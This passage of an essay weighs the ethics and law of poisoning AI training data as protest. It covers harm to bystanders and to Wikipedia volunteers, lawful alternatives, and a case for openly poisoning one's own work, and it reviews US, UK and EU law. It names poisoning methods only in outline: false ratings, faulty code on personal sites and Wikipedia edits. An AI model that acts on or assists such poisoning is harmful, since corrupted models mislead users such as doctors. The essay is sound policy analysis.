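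Failure hurts bystanders most when a model is used for those purposes. A campaign too weak to affect anyone does no harm but achieves nothing, while one strong enough to make doctors stop trusting a medical model would probably have misled some of them first. A protester could avoid this problem only by targeting something that the company values and its users don't need, such as the accuracy of its advertising data.

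Poisoning is rarely a last resort, because people can also boycott a product, opt out of training, stop posting, sue, or campaign for new laws. Complaints against Zoom and a lawsuit against Anthropic both worked. A forum user who has given away the rights to old posts, and whose government shows no interest in the issue, has fewer options. That user could still stop posting, which is lawful and deceives nobody.

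Harm to third parties is the most serious objection. Tanner and colleagues list editing Wikipedia as one way to poison data without technical skill. Vincent and colleagues, who support data leverage, had warned against this in 2021. They thought that poisoning shared resources such as Wikipedia was very likely to do "substantially more harm than good", despite the appeal of affecting Google Search, Bing and Siri at once. They took a similar view of most strikes that keep information out of these resources. Volunteers who have done nothing to deserve the work would have to repair the damage to Wikipedia.

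The case for poisoning is strongest when people alter only their own work, make the alteration public, and leave the company an easy way to avoid the harm. For example, a photographer might post a notice that every image on her site is poisoned and that clean copies are available under licence. A developer that ignored the notice would have little reason to complain, but its customers could still be harmed through no fault of their own.

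### What the law says

Legislators wrote computer-misuse laws with hackers in mind, but the laws are broad enough to cover some data poisoning. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that deliberately corrupting a model causes such damage.

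The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer by someone who intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about doing so. The person must know that the act is unauthorised.

Both laws apply more clearly to false ratings than to false web pages. Someone who submits hundreds of dishonest ratings sends them to the company's computers and probably breaks its terms of service. But if someone publishes faulty code on a personal website, the company gets it only by choosing to collect it with a crawler, perhaps against the owner's wishes, and the owner may never have agreed to the company's terms. No court appears to have decided whether these facts make the damage authorised.

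A company can close the account of a user who breaches its terms and might sue for its losses, but the breach alone does not normally make the user a criminal. Other laws may apply to what a false post says, whatever its effect on AI. A lie about a real person can be defamation, and a false report meant to move share prices can be market manipulation.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to make them resistant to attack, with measures where appropriate to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. A provider therefore could not excuse a dangerous medical system simply by blaming protesters. The Act does not make poisoning a crime, though the computer-crime laws of EU countries might apply to it.

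No prosecution or lawsuit over poisoning an AI model in protest is widely known. To bring a case, a company would have to identify the poisoner, show that this person's data, among billions of other documents, had damaged its model, and prove intent. Poison Fountain's published aims would make intent easy to prove, so the openness that Rawls asks of protesters would also help to convict them.
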